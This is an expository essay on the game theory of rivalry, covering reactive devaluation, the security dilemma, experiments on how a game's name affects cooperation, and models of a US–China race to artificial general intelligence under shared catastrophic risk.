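Concessions and proposals help only if the other side takes them roughly at face value. On January 15, 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages, beginning with a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. The psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues described a similar proposal to pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area, and varied only who they said had made it. Among people who were told it came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent of those told it came from Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger used the term "reactive devaluation" for this tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it.

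Reactive devaluation would be correct in a strictly competitive game, where any outcome B proposes because B prefers it must be worse for A. Even in a mixed game, the source of an offer is some evidence about its value, since the other side may know of a catch. But the other side will also propose things that are good for both, and people who devalue everything an adversary offers will reject those too. Given the analysts' 80 percent, one way to avoid this may be to have a third party propose the terms.

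The pedestrians' suspicion had some basis, because Soviet leaders themselves viewed the plan differently. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko had drafted it. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Gorbachev saw it as a bold move that Reagan might accept. Andrei Grachev, who later became Gorbachev's spokesman, said that Gorbachev "trapped" the Soviet military into supporting very deep cuts. An American could therefore have been right to doubt that the Soviet military wanted such cuts while also believing that Gorbachev did.

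### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how countries that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. He starts from the stag hunt and adds a problem that hunters don't have: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Window bars protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

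Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis accepts that Germany built its navy against Britain, but argues that the British overlooked how their own navy held German colonies and trade hostage, which the Germans knew well.

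Jervis describes two failures of empathy that make the security dilemma worse. Leaders don't see that their own arms frighten others, and they don't see that others may be arming out of fear. The first failure leads to the second because leaders who assume the other side knows they are peaceful see no innocent reason for it to object to their weapons, so they take its objections as proof that it is aggressive. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that a nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

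The asymmetry that Roberts and Davidai measured fits this closely. People who think their own side's gains are good for everyone will find it hard to imagine why anyone would fear those gains. A government that sees its lead in AI as harmless is likely to read a rival's hurry to catch up as ambition rather than fear.

Officials can also leave cooperation out of their calculations. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, but not what would happen if neither did. According to the memorandum, if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. It still recommended building, because the worst result would be for Russia to build alone.

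Not every needless arms race comes from a mistake, though. A government that is peaceful now can't bind its successors. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a race can be certain even when nearly every government would prefer that nobody armed and no government misjudges the odds. Suppose 2 percent of governments would arm whatever happened. Another 5 percent are nervous enough to arm if they see a 2 percent chance of facing an armed rival, so 7 percent will arm. Others would hold back at a 2 percent risk but not at 7 percent, and when they arm too, the risk rises again. If there are enough nervous governments at each step, this continues until everyone arms.

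The same model has an equilibrium in which non-binding messages cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that governments that would always arm are rare enough. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send a friendly message, because both mainly want the other side to stay unarmed. A friendly message therefore doesn't prove friendly intentions. Governments in between, which most want to match whatever the other side does, send a hostile message because it removes the uncertainty.

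### Rivals who do want an advantage

A pessimistic view of a rival's intentions is sometimes correct. Baliga and Sjöström contrast two British attempts to agree on naval limits with Germany. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which the Germans rejected. In 1935 Hitler's government agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily assess Hitler's strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to respect, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany's enemies had "let us slip through the risky zone".

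Jervis thinks Britain made this mistake partly because its leaders had concluded from the First World War that needless suspicion could cause a war. They therefore treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Someone who has just learned about the security dilemma may make the same mistake and see an aggressor as a frightened neighbour.

NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, argues that hostile political goals drive the armaments of the United States' adversaries, and that these adversaries use arms control to gain advantages over it. In its view, the American habit of seeing arms control agreements as non-zero-sum has repeatedly harmed the United States over the past century.

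According to Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, American negotiators in the strategic arms talks of the 1980s and early 1990s used the language of stability to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union. This supports the sceptics' point, since even a country that talks sincerely about shared dangers may want to come out ahead. But it doesn't make the talks zero-sum, because a treaty can favour one side and still leave both better off than without it.

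How cautious a player should be also depends on how much they lose by trusting wrongly. If hunting stag alone yields −6 instead of 0, a player loses 9 by trusting wrongly and still loses 1 by distrusting wrongly, so the chance of cooperation needed to justify hunting stag rises from 75 to 90 percent. A player who correctly puts that chance at 85 percent should then hunt hare, and doing so involves no bias.

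People who argue for racing often have payoffs like these in mind. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought letting the Soviets get there first would make catastrophe almost certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of rivalry over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), similarly identifies conditions under which both countries would pause if they trusted each other, and others under which fear of the rival's first-mover advantage makes racing the only stable outcome.

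Jervis recommends reducing the harm from trusting wrongly, which can help even when neither side knows what the other intends. If hunting stag alone yields 2, a hunter who trusts wrongly loses only 1, and the chance of cooperation needed to justify hunting stag falls to 50 percent. The pessimists who put that chance at 60 percent would then hunt stag, since it would be worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. Inspections reduce the harm by giving warning of a breach while there is still time to respond. Making a rival less vulnerable can even help. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a government that could survive a first strike would have less reason to fear one.

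## How the name given to a game changes the way people play it

The name of a game can change what players expect of each other. Label framing means changing a game's name or description while leaving its rules and payoffs alone. Psychologists and economists have tested its effects for half a century, mostly on students playing for small sums.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known test. In it, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers called the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the other half. People who knew the students had nominated them beforehand as likely to cooperate or likely to defect. The researchers repeated the experiment in Hebrew with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names "Bursa Game" (after the stock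 exchange) and "Kommuna Game", and asked flight instructors to predict what the trainees would do.

Reputation did not predict who would cooperate, but the name of the game had a large effect, both in the first round and overall. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which tabulates eleven label experiments, reports a difference in cooperation of 34.6 percentage points among the Stanford students. Only about two dozen students played under each name, so chance could easily have moved that figure by ten points or more, but the trainees also cooperated more in the game with the friendlier name.

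Accounts differ on how badly the predictors did. According to *Paper* (2012), a blogger's summary of the study, the predictors changed their predictions by 15 to 20 points when they heard the other name, while the real gap in the first round was 30 to 40 points or more. Johanna Mollerstrom, who ran similar experiments with Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and Sara Munkhammar for *Social Framing Effects* (2012), reports that the flight instructors expected no difference. Students who had not played also failed to foresee the gap. The trainees who played the game, however, did expect more cooperation in the Kommuna Game.

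Other experiments have found similar effects. Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) found more cooperation when they presented a prisoner's dilemma as an international negotiation than when they presented it as a business transaction. Kay and Ross (2003) found substantially more cooperation in a "community" game than in a "Wall Street" game.

### Two ways a name could work

Defecting always pays more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a name can make a difference only if some players care about something besides money. The name could then change what they want, for instance by making them more generous towards a fellow member of a "community", or it could change only what they expect the other player to do.

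The payoffs that Mollerstrom and colleagues used show how expectations could matter. Each player got 50 Swedish kronor (almost $7) if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 5. Suppose a player values the other's money as much as their own, but stops caring about it if the other comes out ahead. The outcomes are then worth this much to that player:

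| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player cooperates** | 50 + 50 = 100 | 5 |
| **Player defects** | 80 + 5 = 85 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

For two such players, the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. A player who cooperates with a defector ends up 35 worse off than if they had defected, while one who defects against a cooperator ends up 15 worse off than if they had cooperated. The player should therefore cooperate if the chance that the other will do so is above 35 ÷ (35 + 15), or 70 percent. A name that raises the player's estimate of that chance from 60 to 80 percent would make them switch from defecting to cooperating, even if they cared no more about the other player than before.

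Someone who always valued the other player's money as much as their own would cooperate whatever they expected the other player to do. Even with a defector, cooperating would be worth 5 + 80 = 85 to them, more than the 40 from defecting. A name could change this person's behaviour only by changing how much they cared about the other player's money.

### Taking the guesswork out

Mollerstrom and colleagues separated these explanations in three experiments. In the first, they divided 448 Swedish economics students among four versions of the game, all with options labelled A and B. When two students chose at the same time, 26.4 percent cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9 percent in the "Community Game".

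In the other two versions, a computer chose for the second person, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players did under the same name, and the deciding students knew this, though not the actual rate. The name made almost no difference in these versions, with 26.8 percent cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 percent in the Community Game. If the word "community" simply made people more generous, cooperation should have been clearly higher under that name here too.

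The result is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the expectations account, because the computer was just as likely to cooperate as a person. The researchers favor the explanation that many people want to be kind only to a partner who isn't selfish. When a computer makes the choice, cooperation isn't evidence of the partner's character.

They had originally guessed that people cooperate in a "community" game to look good. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 137 decision-makers in which the passive partner learned both the rules and the decision-maker's choice. The name still had no significant effect.

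In the third experiment, with 272 students, one player moved before the other. Those moving second said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they did not have to guess what the first player would do. In a stag hunt, a hunter who sees a partner waiting by the stag will join in, and the partner, knowing this, will go there in the first place. So if the name works by changing what players expect of each other, it should stop mattering when they take turns, but if it works by making them kinder, those moving second should still respond more kindly in the Community Game. The name had no significant effect on either player, and the researchers concluded that it works through beliefs.

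This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. All the students in the third experiment came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had raised cooperation only from 20.7 to 34.6 percent in the first experiment, just missing statistical significance. Finding no effect there later is therefore not very surprising. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods*, also suggest that taking turns may make a game feel less like a joint effort, so that a cooperative name no longer seems to fit. They call this speculation, but the experiment can't rule it out.

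### When "community" makes people less cooperative

A more direct approach is to ask people what they expect. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt did this in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (2010) with 255 people in Bonn, nearly all students, who played a public goods game in groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters increased by half and shared equally. Each token contributed returned half a token to every player, including the contributor. If nobody contributed, each player ended up with 20 tokens, and if everybody contributed everything, each ended up with 30.

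Some participants read about "the experiment" and others about "the community experiment". After choosing, they guessed what the others had contributed and what the others had guessed, and earned €20 for each exactly correct answer. The averages were:

| Tokens, out of 20 | "Experiment" | "Community experiment" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own contribution | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| What they thought others contributed | 6.6 | 5.3 |
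| What they thought others expected | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The community name seems to have made people less cooperative and more pessimistic, although each difference falls just short of conventional significance. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, says only that people with different backgrounds may associate different things with a word. The researchers later pointed to the German word for community, *Gemeinschaft*. According to Eriksson and Strimling, it has negative connotations in Germany for historical reasons but positive ones in Switzerland, where the same experiment produced higher contributions under the community name.

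The table includes second-order beliefs in its last row because they may affect behaviour directly. Some people feel guilty about giving less than others expect of them. Contributing a token costs the giver half a token, so anyone whose guilt about falling one token short outweighs that loss will contribute exactly what they think the others expect. Participants who thought others expected more did contribute more, as did those who thought others had contributed more. But participants stated their beliefs after making their choices, and Eriksson and Strimling cite older research suggesting that people in such games infer what others will do from their own choices. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because participants' choices influenced their beliefs.

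The name also had the opposite of the expected effect in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where players took turns in a repeated game. Contributions were significantly higher in the "Wall Street" game than in the "Community" game, and the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for beliefs. A name's effect on cooperation thus depends on what it leads the players to expect.

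### Games in which only one person decides

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The recipient makes no move for the dictator to predict, so if a game's name affects play by changing such predictions, it should have no effect here. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) reports that Dreber and colleagues (2013) varied the name of the dictator game and found no effect.

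Goerg and colleagues then compared the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game directly in Cologne, changing the wording of the choice rather than the game's name. Some participants could transfer money to the other person (the "give" wording), while others could transfer the other person's money to themselves, with the same final payoffs available. Among 106 people playing a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high with the "give" wording, and people also expected more cooperation. Among 96 dictators, the wording made no significant difference.

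Other dictator experiments do find effects. In *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, classroom dictators gave away 52 percent on average when the instructions led them to see the task as dividing money, and 35 percent when they saw it as being generous. *Rhetoric matters* (Chang, Chen and Krupka, 2019) provides evidence that wording can influence choices by bringing a social norm to mind. Goerg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more generous when the alternative was called "stealing" or "taking" than when the choice was described as "giving" or "donating".

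Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of words. Players can infer from "community" or "stock market" what kind of people they are playing with, but not which choice is right. The word "stealing" implies that the act is wrong, and people who dislike thinking of themselves as thieves don't need to predict anyone's behaviour before deciding not to steal.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

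The eleven experiments in the 2023 table had inconsistent results. Eight have a figure for the difference the name made, ranging from 34.6 points more cooperation under the friendlier or more cooperative name to 8.9 points less. The simple average of the eight is about 10 points more cooperation. This average is rough because it mixes different games and names and leaves out the three experiments without a figure, including the one in Bonn that backfired. Still, it is far below the Stanford result, which came from one of the smallest samples.

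Names seem to matter less in public goods games with several players than in two-person prisoner's dilemmas. They also seem to matter less when researchers compare a cooperative name with no name instead of with a competitive one. Goerg and colleagues describe an experiment by Engel and Rand (2014) in which people playing without a suggestive name behaved much like those given a cooperative one, which suggests that the competitive name caused most of the difference.

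The 2023 paper's own experiment suggests that repetition matters too. In Zürich, 188 people played a public goods game in groups of four, first once and then for ten rounds with changing partners. In the single game, the name had no effect, with average contributions out of 20 of 11.2 under "Community" and 11.5 under "Wall Street". Over the ten rounds, the averages were 11.2 and 7.4. Both versions started at similar levels, but contributions under "Wall Street" fell to 4.6 by the end. Most of the difference came from people who had shown in an earlier task that they cared about others' payoffs. They kept contributing under "Community" but gave up under "Wall Street".

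This could matter for long rivalries, but the evidence is limited. Each name was used in only two sessions, and people in the same session react to each other for ten rounds, so a few stingy players early on could have lowered contributions for the whole session. Over those ten rounds, contributions in the game without a suggestive name were also closer to the Wall Street level than to the Community level, the opposite of what Engel and Rand found.

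It is also unclear who is most sensitive to names. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women responded strongly to the name of a one-round prisoner's dilemma and men did not. That is hard to reconcile with the Stanford students, who were all men and responded more strongly than almost any group studied since.

### The names players supply themselves

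People may think of a game as something familiar even when it has no name. Eriksson and Strimling ran five studies with almost 1,200 Americans, using a public goods game in which four people could each put up to 100 units into a pot that then doubled. They didn't name the game, but asked participants whether it reminded them of teamwork or of paying taxes. In the first study, where the decisions were hypothetical, the 61 percent who thought of teamwork said they would contribute 55.9 units on average, compared with 44.7 for everyone else. Thinking of taxes made no difference to how much people said they would contribute.

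These figures are close to what the researchers got when they named the game themselves. In another hypothetical version, people said they would contribute 56.9 units to "The Teamwork Game" and 40.7 to "The Paying Taxes Game". When people had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for real, the figures were 58.6 and 49.9, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Eriksson and Strimling think the tax name lowers contributions mainly by stopping people from thinking of teamwork.

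Cooperative people may simply be more likely to think of teamwork. To check, the researchers told some participants in an unnamed game that people commonly put in all of their money, and told others in the same game that people commonly put in none. Hearing about generous players raised the share who thought of teamwork from 63 to 79 percent. In the paid version, it also raised contributions by 14.1 units, of which the researchers attribute about 3.6 to the change in associations. The association therefore seems to have some effect of its own, but a much smaller one than being told what other people do.

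Earlier experience can also affect how people approach a game, just as its name can. In *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2020), people who had just played trust games, in which the players' interests conflict, were more pessimistic about others in a later, unrelated game than people who had just played stag hunts, though neither group had learned how its earlier games turned out. Similarly, two governments that have just had a dispute over tariffs might bring their suspicions to talks about AI, whatever the talks are called.

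### From students to governments and companies

Most of these players were anonymous strangers with a few dollars at stake and almost no information beyond the game's name. Governments and large companies have much more information about each other, staff to analyze it, and far more to lose. Since names seem to work mainly by changing expectations, they should matter less to players with better evidence. The Swedish experiment with turn-taking tentatively supports this, because the name stopped mattering once a player could respond to the other's move. Similarly, a company that can verify that its rival has paused a training run has little need to infer anything from the word "race".

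A name could also matter more outside the laboratory, for two reasons. First, the students knew their payoffs exactly, whereas nobody knows the payoffs of competing over advanced AI. An official who hears this competition called a race may conclude that there is a large prize for coming first, and experiments with fixed payoffs can't detect this kind of effect. Second, the students knew that the experimenter had chosen the name, so they learned nothing about their partner from it. When a president calls AI a race, the rival government learns something about how the president sees it, or at least about what the president wants voters to hear.

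The *Gemeinschaft* result shows that a friendlier name does not necessarily help. A phrase that sounds cooperative in English may sound naive or threatening in Chinese, and the Bonn experiment shows that researchers can misjudge a word even in their own language.

The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that names affect how rivals act, but they don't establish how large the effect would be. Its size depends largely on how close a player already is to changing its mind. Suppose a government will hold back if it sees at least a 75 percent chance that its rival will too, and will race otherwise. If a change of language raises its estimate by ten percentage points, it will now hold back if it started at 70 percent, but will still race if it started at 20.

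## How a shared catastrophe changes the payoffs of an AI race

A government may hold back in an AI race if it is sure enough that its rival will too. How sure it must be depends on what it could gain by racing and what both countries could lose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include both in a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Despite the paper's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared danger is small enough.

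### The same race at three levels of danger

Two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to race by shifting resources away from safety. The country that gets there first receives a prize A. The other receives a smaller prize B, which is still worth having because a country can adopt technology it did not invent. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the harm from a shared catastrophe.

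The term c is an expected loss. If hurried development created a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that each country counted as a loss of 100, c would be 5.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, purely for illustration. If both countries hold back, each expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If one races alone, it expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8, minus c, while the other expects ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, minus c. If both race, each expects 6 − c. Before subtracting the cost, a country therefore gets 2 more by racing alone than by holding back with its rival. This is the gain from racing alone:

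*g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.25 × 8 = 2.*

The table gives country 1's payoff and then country 2's, for three values of c:

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both hold back** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **Only country 1 races** | 8, 4 | 7, 3 | 3, −1 |
| **Only country 2 races** | 4, 8 | 3, 7 | −1, 3 |
| **Both race** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |

When c is 0, the two payoffs add up to 12 in every row, so the game is constant-sum and no agreement could make both countries better off. Racing adds 2 to a country's payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 6 each, the same as if neither had raced. The game is pure conflict even though the loser also gains from AGI, because each country gets at least 2 in any case and they are contesting only the other 8.

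When c is 1, each country still does better by racing. It gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival races. But both now end up with 5 when they could have had 6 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

When c is 5, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. The game is now a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In one equilibrium both countries hold back, and in the other both race.

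The switch happens where c equals g, here 2. Below that point a country wants to race even if it is certain that its rival won't, while above it a country races only because it fears that its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. It argues that the assumptions that make people want to race, such as that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

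### The part of the game that a scoreboard shows

Any two-player game is the sum of a shared game, in which both players always get the same payoff, and a competitive game, which is zero-sum. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to find the two parts. In each outcome, the shared part is the average of the two payoffs and the competitive part is half the difference between them. If only country 1 races when c is 5, for instance, the payoffs are 3 and −1. The average is 1 and half the difference is 2, so country 1 gets 1 + 2 and country 2 gets 1 − 2. The whole game splits like this:

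| c = 5 | Payoffs | Shared part | Competitive part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both hold back** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Only country 1 races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Only country 2 races** | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Both race** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The 2 in the competitive column is g. It does not depend on c, because a loss that both countries suffer in full cancels out when we subtract one payoff from the other. The loss appears only in the shared column, where a race by either country lowers the shared payoff from 6 to 6 − c. If c were 500, the shared payoff would fall to −494 and the competitive column would not change.

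An analyst who asks only who is ahead is looking only at the competitive column. Rankings of AI models, chip counts and estimates of one country's lead in months are useful evidence about that column, since g depends on them, but no one can tell from them whether the race is a constant-sum game, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A government that cares only about its rank also ignores everything else, but by choice, because it treats the competitive part as the whole game.

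Kalai and Kalai devised the split to work out what two players should agree on if they can sign binding contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors would both choose the beach and earn a combined $400 a day. They would earn $680 if the vendor with the higher profit per customer took the beach and the other went to the airport. Kalai and Kalai's solution is for them to do this and for the beach vendor to pay the other $160, which reflects how well each would do in the competitive part. In the AI race above, the solution is for both countries to hold back, and neither pays because they are equally placed.

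### How much trust holding back requires

Without a binding contract, each country has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Racing gains 2 in either case, since 8 is 2 more than 6 and 6 is 2 more than 4. But racing adds the cost c only if the rival holds back, because otherwise both countries will pay c anyway. The expected gain from racing is therefore g and the expected cost is q × c, so holding back is better when

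*q > g ÷ c.*

With c at 5, the threshold is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. A government that thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to hold back expects ½ × 6 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5 from holding back and ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 from racing, so it should hold back. At 30 percent, it expects 1.1 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it should race.

A greater danger lowers the threshold, from 80 percent when c is 2.5 to 10 percent when c is 20. When c is 1, the formula gives 200 percent, which no estimate can exceed, so the game is the prisoner's dilemma again. But the threshold never reaches zero. A government certain that its rival will race should race too, even if c is 500, because its own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race over time in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy.

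Promises of restraint are weak evidence of what a rival will do, because a country that intends to race also gains if the other holds back (3 instead of 1 when c is 5). Abraham and colleagues think that to cooperate, the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's actions as well as a shared view of the danger.

### Racing or holding back, round after round

Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds. If both countries know which round is the last, repeating a prisoner's dilemma doesn't help them cooperate. Neither has any reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has any reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. If there is no known last round, the threat of future retaliation can deter both from racing, as it did for Skyrms's trigger players. But AGI ends the game when it arrives, so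 a country that breaks an agreement may win before the other can punish it.

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 is repeated, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. The countries agree to hold back, but if either races, both will race from then on. For now, this example leaves out anything they earn from AI before AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is worth 6. A country that breaks it has a 10 percent chance of racing alone when AGI arrives, which is worth 7, and a 90 percent chance of ending up in a mutual race, which is worth 5. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than 6, so the country keeps it. If AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving in each round, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, and the agreement would collapse.

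In this example, the agreement holds as long as c is greater than g times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. Retaliation therefore deters least when AGI seems close. A round is the time one country needs to notice that the other is racing and respond. Better monitoring shortens the round, which makes AGI less likely to arrive before that country responds.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also affect whether a country races. Suppose again that c = 5, and that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, a country gets nine rounds of ordinary AI income first, on average. Racing alone lowers its final payoff from 6 to 3. But if racing alone also earned it more than 3 extra points over those nine rounds, or a third of a point per round, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. Abraham and colleagues do not say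 which pace earns more. Faster releases could win customers, but accidents could drive them away.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a US–China prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose to sabotage each other. Adding repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI, that accumulate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that adjust their speed continuously and finds that racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk is moderate.

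### When one country is ahead

The two countries have been identical so far, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues give one of them a lead. Each country either pauses, which they treat as perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that country wins. Racing also adds 0.15 to a country's capability relative to a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both countries lose some multiple of that. A small lead nearly guarantees victory when there is little uncertainty about the technology, but either country could win when there is a lot.

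The model has four possible outcomes. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be for each one to occur, according to the paper's formulas, when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). A value of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Outcome | What the countries do | Cost, equal rivals | Cost, leader ahead by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
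| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With equal rivals and a cost below 8.9, the results resemble the RAND game's, with a range of costs in which both countries race, then one in which the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With a lead of 0.2, trust is no longer the problem, but the laggard may still race. Its chance of winning is 12 percent if both countries pause and 38 percent if it races, so it takes the risk if a catastrophe is not too costly. The leader still has a 62 percent chance of winning safely, so it would rather keep pausing than add a danger of its own. The laggard's choice also depends on how hostile the rivals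 are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Safe harmony has no counterpart in the RAND game, where both countries race if each expects the other to, however large c is. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one races, so the other can't reduce it by pausing. In Roussel's model, only the winner's choice affects the risk. A country that pauses while an equal rival races might still win, and do so safely, so pausing lowers the risk from 15 to about 12 percent. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning that come from racing.

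Restraint also becomes easier when winning matters less. For equal rivals, if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the boundaries of the trust range fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. That uncertainty will presumably shrink as countries get closer to superintelligence, which would make a pause harder to sustain later than now. These boundaries depend on the 15 percent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, and on limiting the choice to a complete pause or a race. They suspect that slower, safer development would be best under some conditions.

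### What rivals know about each other

Both the lead and the trade of safety for speed come from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival's AI works. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

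Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| | Nobody's known | Only their own | Everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
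| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As one would expect, lower enmity reduces the danger and additional teams increase it. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases it. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities gain too little from reducing safety, so both choose complete safety. But if the leader knows that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it must cut its safety to 0.1 to stay in front, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

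This finding depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows luck to play a part and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. States that discover they are close still cut corners, but states that discover they are far apart compete less, and in most races the second effect is larger.

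The information in these models is about how capable a rival is, whereas Abraham and colleagues want verification of whether a rival is racing. In their game, such verification can only help. In practice, inspectors who confirm that a country is holding back might also discover that it is only weeks behind. If small leads are decisive, it would be safer for the inspectors to report only that the country is holding back.

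Armstrong and colleagues also set the value of a disaster at 0, so a team with an enmity of 1 loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues allow the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win, and in the table for their model, a mutual pause is stable only when it does.

### Unequal dangers and different estimates

In the RAND game, the catastrophe hurts both countries equally. It could instead lower country 1's payoff by the full 5 but country 2's by only 1, perhaps because country 2 can shield itself from the consequences. Country 2 would then prefer to race whatever country 1 does. Country 1 can foresee this, so it would race as well and get 1 instead of −1. They would end up with 1 and 5, although each would have had 6 if both had held back.

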